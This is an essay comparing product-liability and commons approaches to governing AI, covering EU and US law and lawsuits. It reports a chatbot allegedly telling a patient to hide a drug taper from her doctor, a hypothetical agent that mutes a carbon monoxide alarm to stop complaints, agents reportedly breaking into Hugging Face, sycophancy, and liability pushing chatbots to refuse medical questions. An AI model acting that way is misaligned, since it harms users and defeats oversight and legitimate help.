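# Governing AI as a Manufactured Product or as a Shared Environment

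## What it means to call AI a product or a shared environment

Lawyers and regulators think about artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways, as a product or as a shared environment. Under the product framing, the maker of an identifiable system has duties, which courts enforce through liability or regulators enforce through checks before sale. Under the environment framing, regulators govern the condition of a resource or space that many people share and many systems affect. Examples include the web, the body of text that later AI models learn from, and the networks in which AI agents deal with one another.

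A lawsuit from October 2026 fits the product framing well because there is a victim, a company that built the system, a log of what the chatbot wrote and a date. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old from Seattle, took the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for epilepsy. She was about to start job interviews and worried that the drug was affecting her speech. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), her parents allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT drew up a plan to take her from 400 milligrams a day to nothing in about 25 days, and that she died on or about 12 February. Their eight claims include product liability. The drug's US label recommends a taper of at least two weeks, so the argument in court may depend less on the original schedule than on the other allegations. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports allegations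 that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions, explained her symptoms as part of recovery, and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor. OpenAI has replied that Wan used an older version that is no longer available. No court has ruled on any of this, and cause of death will be hard to argue.

Suppose instead that over several years thousands of site owners publish chatbot-written pages about epilepsy drugs. Most of the pages are roughly right, but they copy one another, leave out the exceptions and cite papers nobody opened. Eventually they outnumber the pages that neurologists and patients wrote. Someone who searches the web for how to stop lamotrigine has more trouble finding the answer, and a company that trains its next model on the web includes the same pages. This harm has no particular victim. Several companies' models wrote the pages, and the web's information about lamotrigine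 didn't become unreliable on any particular day.

The example is invented, but people who maintain shared text already complain of a similar problem. Williams (2026) reports in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with the help of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because so many were unacceptable.

### The parts of product law

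The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is a useful example of treating AI as a product because its definition of a product covers software, including AI systems. It entered into force on 8 December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

The manufacturer is whoever develops or produces the product, has someone else design or make it, or puts their own name on it. This includes a company that provides an AI system. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what the injured person expected, and courts have more than one test for this. Placing a product on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of business,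 whether or not anyone pays for it, so a free chatbot counts as much as a paid one.

The maker of a toaster usually loses control of it at that moment. But the European Union considers a software company to be in control for as long as it can send out updates, and holds it liable for defects that its updates, or the system's own continued learning, introduce later.

Liability applies after an injury. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the liability is strict, meaning they do not have to prove that the maker was careless. Makers who expect to pay for injuries have a reason to prevent them, even though nobody has inspected the product in advance. Certification requires a maker to show that a product meets set requirements before selling it, a procedure that EU law calls conformity assessment. The same product can be subject to both. Lawfare,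 a US publication on law and security, gives the example of drugs and medical devices, where the Food and Drug Administration reviews aggregate data on risks and benefits before sale and injured patients can still sue afterwards.

One practical reason to call AI a product is that somebody can test a product again. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes a man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting out table salt and ended up in hospital with psychosis. His doctors put similar questions to the chatbot, and it again suggested bromide salt without warning about the dangers of taking too much.

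Product law also has two limits that matter here. First, the directive does not treat information as a product, so its rules do not cover the content of an e-book or a media file. ChatGPT is therefore covered, but apparently not a web page that somebody wrote with it. Second, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage: death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination does not qualify on its own. Nothing on the list is close to the harm of an encyclopaedia becoming slightly less trustworthy.

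### The parts of environmental thinking

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. The standard illustration is a pasture open to everyone, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin used in 1968 to argue that shared resources end in ruin. Suppose an extra cow brings its owner a benefit *b* and does damage *c* to the grass, and *n* herders share the damage equally. The owner gains by adding the cow whenever *b* is greater than *c*/*n*, but the herders as a group lose whenever *b* is less than *c*. With a hundred herders, an owner still gains by adding a cow that brings a benefit of 2 and does 100 in damage, because the owner bears only 1 of the 100.

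*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines a common-pool resource as one that is hard to keep people out of and where one person's use leaves less for others. Overgrazing damages such a resource, a pasture, by taking something away, but generated text does damage as pollution does, by adding something. Information pollution is content that makes a shared body of information less reliable or useful for everyone who draws on it.

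Hardin assumed that nobody governs the pasture, but the political economist Elinor Ostrom objected that shared resources are seldom ungoverned. She documented irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and alpine pastures that their users had run for long periods, some for centuries, under their own rules. From these cases she drew eight design principles. Successful groups tend, for instance, to draw clear boundaries around the resource and its users, let the people affected by the rules help change them, watch for breaches, and start with mild penalties before harsher ones. Commons governance means arrangements of this kind.

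Wikipedia's restriction on machine-written contributions looks much like the institutions Ostrom described, because the encyclopaedia has identifiable editors who can revert a page. The open web has no defined membership and no one who can exclude offenders. The commons literature therefore offers more to particular sites and archives than to the web as a whole, at least until someone finds a boundary for the web that can be enforced.

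One objection to comparing information to a pasture is that information is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. Copying a dataset, for example, leaves the original intact. Garrido-Merchán responds with a point from Ostrom and Charlotte Hess that the content may be inexhaustible, but people's capacity to store it, check it and track its origins is limited. With web text, people can deplete its reliability, the attention of those who check it, and the willingness of others to keep contributing.

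Attention is the easiest of these to picture. A model can draft a plausible article or software patch in about a minute, and the volunteer who receives it may need an hour to find out whether it is any good. Williams compares the effect on software maintainers, encyclopaedia editors and journals to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a website with requests until it can serve nobody. Williams also calls the consequences for contributors' motivation dire, a believable claim, but one made without any measurement. In the same article, Williams acknowledges that AI now adds good material to the commons, including a large number of new mathematical results, so its externalities can also be beneficial.

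### From the web to a model and back

AI developers start building a model by collecting text from web pages in bulk. Williams notes that different companies reuse the same basic collections of public data, such as the Common Crawl archive. The text then goes through two stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict. The developer's software feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might follow. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that did follow would have received a higher probability. Written as a formula, training lowers the average of

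−log *p*(next token | all the tokens before it)

over a very large body of text. The formula contains no term for truth, and none for whether a person or a machine wrote the passage. If a mistake is common enough in the collection, then predicting it well lowers the score just as predicting a fact does. Any sorting of good text from bad has to come from the people who choose the collection, or from a later stage.

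That later stage, post-training, uses much less text than pretraining and selects it far more carefully. It uses sample conversations, ratings of the model's answers by people or other models, and problems whose solutions a program can check. It turns a predictor of web pages into a model that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses certain requests. How thoroughly it can undo a tendency learned in pretraining is an empirical question that matters to anyone worried about the state of the web.

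Once the model is in use, some of its output ends up in articles, product reviews, forum posts and code, and the next round of data collection picks up part of it. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) describes generated content as "polluting" shared resources and warns that, if uncontrolled, it could return through scraped training data and make models more repetitive, more biased and less capable. Researchers call this model collapse, though they do not all define the term the same way.

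Text drops out of the loop at every stage. Most chatbot conversations never become public pages, and developers discard much of what they collect. Machine-written text is also not inherently bad for training, since developers produce synthetic data on purpose and select what they keep. Whether the loop exists is a separate question from how much AI text is on the web and whether that amount does harm.

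The loop does show that the effects cross company lines, since one developer's model can learn from a page that a rival's model wrote. Like the herder, a site owner who fills a domain with unchecked text bears almost none of the harm to later models. Large developers bear more of it, because there are few of them and they all need usable text. Unlike the site owner, they therefore have some reason of their own to care about the condition of the web, but they still do not bear the harm to readers.

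### Few people hold either view in pure form

A car can have bad brakes and an exhaust that works as designed but still adds to smog. The law treats the car as a product when it deals with the brakes and as a source of pollution when it deals with the exhaust, and it addresses much of the exhaust problem by putting duties on the manufacturer. AI can likewise be treated as a product for some problems and as a shared environment for others.

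Most writers on the subject mix the two framings or want something else. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht accepts that today's AI systems are products, but objects that product rules judge each system by its separate harms and miss effects that build up across many of them. Leicht prefers policy aimed at the inputs to AI (the companies that build it and the control of data, computing power and models), which is not an environmental approach either. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, calls for a move from safe models to "safe ecosystems", but also describes the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI and largely a set of duties on providers, as vital. By an ecosystem, Terren means the institutions that deploy AI, with their incentives and oversight, and says little about the web. For Garrido-Merchán, the commons is what AI is made from (data, computing power, model weights), and the question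 is whether communities could own and run it together.

Some proposals deliberately combine the framings. Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* models its proposal on a Vermont law that recovers the costs of climate damage, which is environmental and diffuse, from specific companies with very large past emissions.

### Five harms to test the framings on

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers, their users and the public intend. A harm is alignment-relevant if it comes from AI acting against those intentions, or if it makes later AI harder to keep aligned. The second condition covers damage to training text that has not yet hurt anyone. The product and environment framings differ in how they treat five kinds of harm.

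If the allegations hold up, the Wan case is an example of injury to one person. The public doesn't want a chatbot to coach a patient to keep secrets from a doctor, and presumably its maker doesn't either, although the parents allege that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safeguards.

AI can contaminate the text used to train later models, which might make those models less accurate, less varied or worse behaved. According to one hypothesis, called self-fulfilling misalignment, models learn to misbehave from the many pages that describe AI misbehaving.

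Cumulative harm comes from many systems together, each of which might pass any reasonable inspection. Leicht compares this to smartphones. If phones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, which people still dispute, no single handset or app did it, and stricter review of any one of them would not have prevented it.

Unreleased models can cause harm when a company uses them internally for research or testing, whether or not it later releases them to the public. Leicht holds that product regulation misses this harm. That may not be entirely true of European law. The European Union counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and its directive covers products first used in the course of business even if they never go on sale. It is much less clear whether an experiment inside a laboratory counts as such use.

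The last kind of harm comes from a rare, severe failure of a single model. Product law covers it in principle, because the model has an identifiable maker and the failure has victims. But liability pays out only after the harm is done, and there would most likely be far more victims than the company had the money to compensate.

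## Making AI companies liable for defective products

The epilepsy suit against OpenAI relies partly on a rule that courts already apply to cars, drugs and kettles: whoever makes a defective product pays for the injuries it causes. Supporters of AI liability want courts and legislators to confirm that the rule covers AI. Much of the dispute is about whether the rule is meant for software that produces sentences.

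### The case for treating AI like other goods

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) argues that American judges have widened product liability each time a new technology put the public in a new kind of danger. Under the nineteenth-century rule, people could sue only someone they had a contract with, so a dealer could sue a car maker but an injured driver could not. Early in the twentieth century, *MacPherson v. Buick* let the driver sue the manufacturer for carelessness. By mid-century, most goods came from factories whose methods outsiders couldn't inspect, and courts stopped requiring proof of carelessness. Manufacturers were better placed to test the goods, and they could insure against injuries or spread the cost over all buyers through the price. Sharkey thinks AI is the next such technology.

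Strict liability covers products but not services, so AI companies face it only if their systems count as products. Providers of services, such as doctors and architects, are liable only for carelessness. American courts have often decided whether something is a product by considering whether it is tangible, a test that is hard to apply to a chatbot. Sharkey proposes that courts consider whether the reasons for strict liability apply, especially mass production and the risk of widespread harm. Some courts already reason this way. A federal court in Hawaii found that scuba lessons were not a product because the operator marketed them to a small group of people, and a federal appeals court found that navigation charts were a product because the publisher mass-produced them without tailoring them to individual customers. Under this approach, ChatGPT is a product because all its users start from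 the same underlying system. An agent that a developer has tuned on one law firm's past work looks more like a service.

Judges could reject this approach. A California state court concluded that product liability was unsuitable for social media, noting that users share an algorithm but do not experience the platform uniformly. As a fallback, Sharkey proposes putting liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most easily prevent the harm. When a pedestrian sued the ride-hailing company Lyft, claiming that its app had distracted a driver, a Florida court treated the app as a product largely because Lyft was best placed to control the danger.

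Sharkey also values lawsuits for the information they bring out. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, who said that the leading companies wanted large language models to be regulated but had no good suggestions for how to do it. A regulator in that position can't write sensible rules, but injured people can sue in the meantime, and regulators learn from their cases where the dangers are and which precautions work.

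The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that campaigns on the design of consumer technology, also wants the law to class AI systems as products, so that developers have a financial reason to look for dangers before release. In Europe the argument is more often about fairness. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament (MEP), told colleagues in October that when a phone charger explodes in the house, people call it junk, not innovative, and make the manufacturer pay.

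### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its blueprint. The classic case is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. A design defect is a danger in the blueprint itself, so every copy has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that isn't obvious.

Manufacturing defects should be rare in AI because copies of a model are identical, though a company could mistakenly load a corrupted file or release the wrong version. Nearly all the claims in the news are about design or warnings. For these claims, American strict liability is less strict than its name suggests. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of US law, endorsed a single test based on what ordinary consumers expect. As design claims multiplied, judges found the test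 unsuited to them, and most US courts now weigh a design's risks against its benefits.

A simplified version of the test fits on one line. Leaving out a precaution is unreasonable when

*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *N* × *L*

where *B* is what the precaution costs per year, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are each user's yearly risk of injury without it and with it, *N* is the number of users and *L* is the loss from one injury. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, one in a million of them suffers a serious injury each year, and each injury is a loss of $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A filter that passes dangerous conversations to a trained person would halve the risk and so save $5 million. If it costs $2 million a year, a design without it is defective. If it costs $8 million, the company may leave it out, and the five people it would have protected get nothing on this ground.

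The cost has to include lost usefulness. Experts will mostly fight about that part, and nobody knows with any confidence how much users would pay to avoid an interruption. Suppose the $2 million filter also interrupts 8 million harmless conversations a year, and users would pay 50 cents to avoid each interruption. That adds $4 million, so the filter now costs $6 million in total to save $5 million and is no longer required.

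Under true strict liability, the company that installs the filter still pays for the five remaining injuries, so it has a reason to keep looking for a better filter, including one that no claimant or judge has thought of. It owes nothing more under the cost-benefit test once it has taken the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

### A claim under the European directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is tested against the safety that people are entitled to expect, with no cost-benefit formula. An invented case shows how a claim would work. A family in Ghent subscribes to an AI agent that runs the heating. A Belgian energy company sells the agent under its own brand, and an American company built the model inside it. Over the winter, the agent learns that the family complains whenever the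 carbon monoxide alarm goes off, so it mutes the alarm, and the father ends up in hospital.

The agent is a product even though it runs on somebody else's servers and the family only rents access. Recital 13, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes clear that cloud software counts as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into something it sells becomes liable for the software's defects. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial activity.

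The energy company is a manufacturer because its name is on the agent. The American company is also liable if its model is a defective component that made the agent defective. The father can recover the whole sum from either company, and neither can use its terms of service to avoid liability. If a foreign manufacturer is out of reach, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the Union is liable as well. If a third firm had substantially retrained the agent without the manufacturer's consent and put it back on the market, that firm would count as the manufacturer of the retrained agent.

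To decide whether the agent is defective, the court would consider how people foreseeably use it, what other devices it connects to, whom it is for, and its ability to go on learning. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse by children, and a warning in the manual doesn't excuse an otherwise defective product. Showing that nobody programmed the agent to mute alarms would not help the developer. The European Union states in recital 32 that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. For AI alignment this may be the most important sentence in the text, because it makes the company that trained the system pay for harm caused by unintended learned behaviour.

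Unlike the maker of older goods, the maker of an updatable agent can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, because it still controls the agent. This is true even if the cause was only a missing safety update. The energy company could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at any time before the agent left its control. How well this defence works for AI will depend on how courts describe the defect. Researchers have long known that trained systems find shortcuts their designers didn't intend, but probably nobody had predicted that this agent would find one involving this alarm. Member states may abolish the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so.

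The father can recover medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain if Belgian law allows it. If the agent had also deleted the family's photographs, he could claim the cost of restoring them unless a free backup existed.

He then has to prove his case, but the companies hold nearly all the evidence. Once he has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order them to disclose relevant evidence in a form a layperson can follow, while protecting trade secrets. They may also have to compile documents that do not yet exist. If they refuse, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also presumes a defect if he shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm, or that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, for example by lacking a legally required activity log. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that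 it caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind.

The presumption most useful against AI companies covers cases that are too complex to prove. If the father still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the model works, or even why its workings make the proof hard. The companies can rebut all these presumptions. Mondaq's *Defective by design* cites a similar ruling from 2015, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. That reasoning would seem to suit an AI model well, since every user gets the same one.

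The father has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. The right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products supplied after that date, and the 1985 directive it replaces covered products supplied before it, so neither applied to products launched on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. A chatbot launched years earlier can still come under the new rules if an update or its own learning substantially modifies it, because that counts as supplying it again. If a member state is late in writing the new directive into national law, an injured person there generally cannot invoke it directly against a private company and must rely on the courts to interpret existing law in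 line with it.

### The directive that Brussels withdrew

The product directive doesn't help people harmed by someone's careless use of AI. Suppose a hospital runs a sound diagnostic system on patients it was never meant for. The system has no defect, so a harmed patient must prove negligence under national law, which varies by country. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such cases. It would have given claimants better access to evidence and let courts presume that the fault caused the harm unless the defendant proved otherwise. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Petruta Pirvan, a consultant writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls what remains a regulatory vacuum. National negligence law still applies, so that description is too strong, but these claimants don't get the help with proof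 that people suing over defective products now get.

In a debate on 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about whether to revive the proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake, and Van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that would also cover testing and development. Some of the pressure came from an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

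Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the package that delayed a core part of the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. According to the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the Act sufficient for autonomous agents. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute names the centre-right's Axel Voss among the MEPs who see gaps, so the split does not exactly follow party lines. The Act's defenders can reasonably argue that it helps prevent harm, but its fines don't compensate people who have been hurt.

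### The American lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Her decision only allowed the case to continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial, so the ruling remains the view of one trial judge.

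The main litigation has since moved to San Francisco. By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict liability. The families answer that the company's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects. Most of the suits also plead negligence, which would survive even if the court ruled that ChatGPT is a service.

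KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes one of the newest lawsuits, which concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT acted as his philosophy mentor, and that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceptively calling its products safe when they were not. A state can win on that charge without persuading a court that ChatGPT is a product. The complaints also cite agents that acted against their users' intentions, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

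Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products or services. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective design and missing warnings. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If the final wording stays close to that, a bystander might not have to prove a defect, only that the model did something its developer did not intend, which is close to a definition of misalignment.

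### Where the product ends and information begins

Judge Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas expressed in it dates back at least to *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, decided in 1991. People who had become severely ill from eating mushrooms they picked with the help of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* sued its publisher. A federal appeals court rejected their product claims, holding that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not. Other judges had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court reasoned that a chart is a technical tool that people use directly, while the encyclopaedia was like a book on how to use a chart. Later courts followed *Winter* in cases about travel guides, nursing textbooks and diet books.

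The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Krone* (case C-65/20) in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not an inherent characteristic of the printed newspaper. The reader could still sue for negligence under Austrian law. Recital 13 of the new directive likewise excludes information, and it extends the exclusion to mere source code.

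Sharkey mentions an AI system that has already put someone in hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom, and asks whether its output was more like the chart or the book. The chart seems the better comparison, because a person points a phone at a mushroom to identify it, much as a pilot reads the height of a hill from a chart. The reasoning in *Krone* may also favour the claimant, since answering questions is a chatbot's main purpose, while horseradish advice is incidental to a newspaper. A European court could decide either way, and none has yet ruled on the question under the directive, which does not yet apply.

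Claimants try to avoid the problem by challenging the product's design. A court can decide whether an app should have had parental controls without ruling on whether any sentence in it was true or should have been published. The remedy also doesn't require the company to suppress an idea, which matters in the United States because the constitution protects speech. In the federal litigation over social media and young people, the judge went through the platforms feature by feature and allowed claims about missing parental and screen-time controls, among others, to proceed. Sharkey notes that when Google defended its video recommendations before the US Supreme Court in 2023, its lawyer said she was worried about claims over product design and not about defamation.

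A rough test of whether a claim concerns design or content is whether the company could have fixed the fault without deciding what its chatbot may say about a subject. The Habib complaint contains both kinds of claim. Failing to stop the conversation or alert anyone is a matter of design. The alleged "dark philosophical statements" are much nearer to content, and OpenAI could compare them to a book about the Stoics. Medical cases are harder to classify. A Florida pastor says that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A claim over bad advice in a medical textbook would fail under *Winter*.

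Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents in the epilepsy case allege ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. That allegation fits poorly with a product claim, because medical practice is the standard example of a service.

The test starts to fail for chatbots because so much of their design shows up only as words. Sycophancy, for example, is the tendency of some models to agree with and flatter the user. Developers shape this tendency in post-training, and anybody can measure it by running the same thousand prompts through two versions of a model, even though no single flattering sentence is a defect. If the claimant shows that one version encourages users' delusions three times as often as an equally useful one, the claim is about how the company built the model, even if all the evidence is text. Such claims look more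 promising than claims about single answers, but they need expert testing that most families can't afford.

### When the only loss is money

If the heating agent had emptied the family's bank account without injuring anyone, the father would have no claim under the directive, and American product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss. This is a large omission because people increasingly use AI agents to shop, pay and move money. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports. A customer could sue the agent's maker for breach of contract or negligence, but without the directive's presumptions. Compensation depends on the type of damage, however badly the agent misbehaved, so an agent that deliberately deceived its user out of her savings would cost its maker less under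 these rules than one that accidentally deleted her holiday photographs.

### Does liability slow useful products?

Critics worry that the threat of large damages will make companies hold back products that would do more good than harm. Sharkey reports a version of this concern from the law professor Thomas Merrill, who cited fracking, which cracks rock with pressurised fluid to release oil and gas. Europe held off because of the risks, while the United States went ahead and many of the feared harms never happened. But Merrill's example is mainly an argument against regulating before harm occurs. Product liability is close to the American approach he praises, since companies can sell what they like and pay only if someone is hurt.

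Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, compares liability with a ban using the example of a steam railway whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. A ban would stop both the fires and the trains. Under liability, the railway pays for the burnt crops and raises its fares, and it closes only if the fires destroy more than the trains are worth. Wentworth's historical example is workers' compensation, which made American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Employers kept hiring and fitted safety devices to their machines, and accident rates fell. The comparison with AI is imperfect because employers paid according to a fixed schedule and workers gave up the right to sue for more, whereas AI companies face juries, who may add punitive damages to the actual loss. Wentworth opposes punitive damages because a company that must pay far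 more than the harm it did is in much the same position as one facing a ban.

Wentworth would also make developers pay when users deliberately misuse AI, and several readers objected. One argued that manufacturers can often design a product to withstand careless users at little cost, but a malicious user adapts to each safeguard and is the person who can most easily prevent the harm. Wentworth conceded part of this and suggested that the manufacturer should pay the victim and then recover the money from the culprit. The manufacturer would still bear whatever the culprit couldn't pay, which might be more than the manufacturer could afford.

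The railway example also depends on the company collecting most of the value it creates, so that it can pay for the damage and stay in business. A chatbot that catches a dangerous drug interaction may save a life, but its developer earns only $20 a month from that user, and often nothing. If the chatbot gives someone else a fatal answer, the damages could run to millions. A developer that pays for all the harm its chatbot causes but earns only a small share of the benefit will be too cautious, and may make the chatbot refuse medical questions. American courts can include the benefits in the cost-benefit test, where a jury has to estimate them. The European test doesn't explicitly include them, so if liability does make companies withdraw useful medical features, it will probably happen in Europe first.

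## Certifying AI systems before sale

Certification checks an AI system before it is sold, whereas liability applies only after someone gets hurt. The simplest argument for checking first is that money can't undo some harms, such as death.

Many people also never find out that a system has harmed them. A woman whom a hiring program ranks 300th out of 400 gets the same polite email as everybody else, and she can't sue over a fault she doesn't know about. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, similarly says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly in a job application.

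Buyers can't properly check AI systems themselves. An employer can try hiring software on a few applications, but it can't see the training data or run thousands of comparisons. Suppose two companies each sell such software to 1,000 employers, and proper testing costs €300,000 a year. A company that tests has to charge each customer €300 more a year. Since employers can't see the difference, many will buy the cheaper software, and the company that tests will lose customers unless it stops testing. If the law requires both companies to test, testing no longer puts either at a disadvantage.

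### A hiring tool under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and lists others as high-risk, including sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. A company in Lyon that uses a language model to build software for scoring supermarket and call-centre job applications would therefore be selling a high-risk system. The same model would not need certification for writing wedding speeches.

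A provider can keep its system out of the high-risk group if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a common format. The provider has to document that judgement, and the authorities can ask to see it. The Lyon company can't use this exception, because the Act rules it out for systems that profile individual people.

If an employer instead told a general chatbot to rank the applicants, that would change the chatbot's purpose, and the Act would treat the employer as the provider of a high-risk system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, requires the original developer to give such a provider documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing. However, the developer does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its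 system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do this.

The Lyon company has to manage risks for as long as its software is in use. It lists the ways the software could harm applicants, including through misuse it can reasonably foresee. It then reduces those risks and tests the result against thresholds it set beforehand. One danger is that the software has learned from past hiring decisions to mark people down for a gap after parental leave. To test for this, staff could take 5,000 real applications, add an eighteen-month gap to a copy of each and compare the scores. The Act doesn't specify how large a difference is acceptable, so the company has to set a limit and justify it.

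Some tests require data that privacy law normally prohibits providers from using, such as applicants' ethnicity or disabilities. The Omnibus lets providers use such data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data isn't adequate, and requires them to delete it afterwards.

The company also has to document how it built and tested the software, tell employers how accurate it is, and design it to keep logs and let recruiters overrule its scores.

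Many of these duties are vague. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC draft at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission staff review each standard and, if it matches the Act, publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers. A company may use another method, but it must itself show that the method is good enough.

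The conformity assessment comes next. For some products, an outside organisation called a notified body carries it out. According to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a national authority designates these organisations, which must be independent of the provider. Hiring software doesn't need a notified body, because among the listed high-risk uses, the Act currently provides for outside assessment only of biometric systems, such as face recognition. The Lyon company therefore checks its own documents and procedures, signs a declaration that the software meets the requirements, registers it in an EU database and adds the CE mark. Some buyers will probably assume that somebody independent tested the software, but only the maker has assessed it.

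After the sale, the company must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. If the software doesn't comply with the rules, the company must correct it, switch it off, withdraw it or recall it. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents, evaluate the software themselves and impose fines. If the company substantially modifies the software, it must repeat the conformity assessment.

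### Late standards and later deadlines

The Lyon company doesn't have to do any of this yet. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. National Law Review notes that these include employment, education and credit. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

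The European Parliament and Council cite late standards and slow national authorities as the reasons. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. According to Marcelin, the Commission's list of national contact points covered 8 of the 27 member states by March 2026.

The standards are even further behind. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work by skipping the usual formal vote on drafts that did well in consultation.

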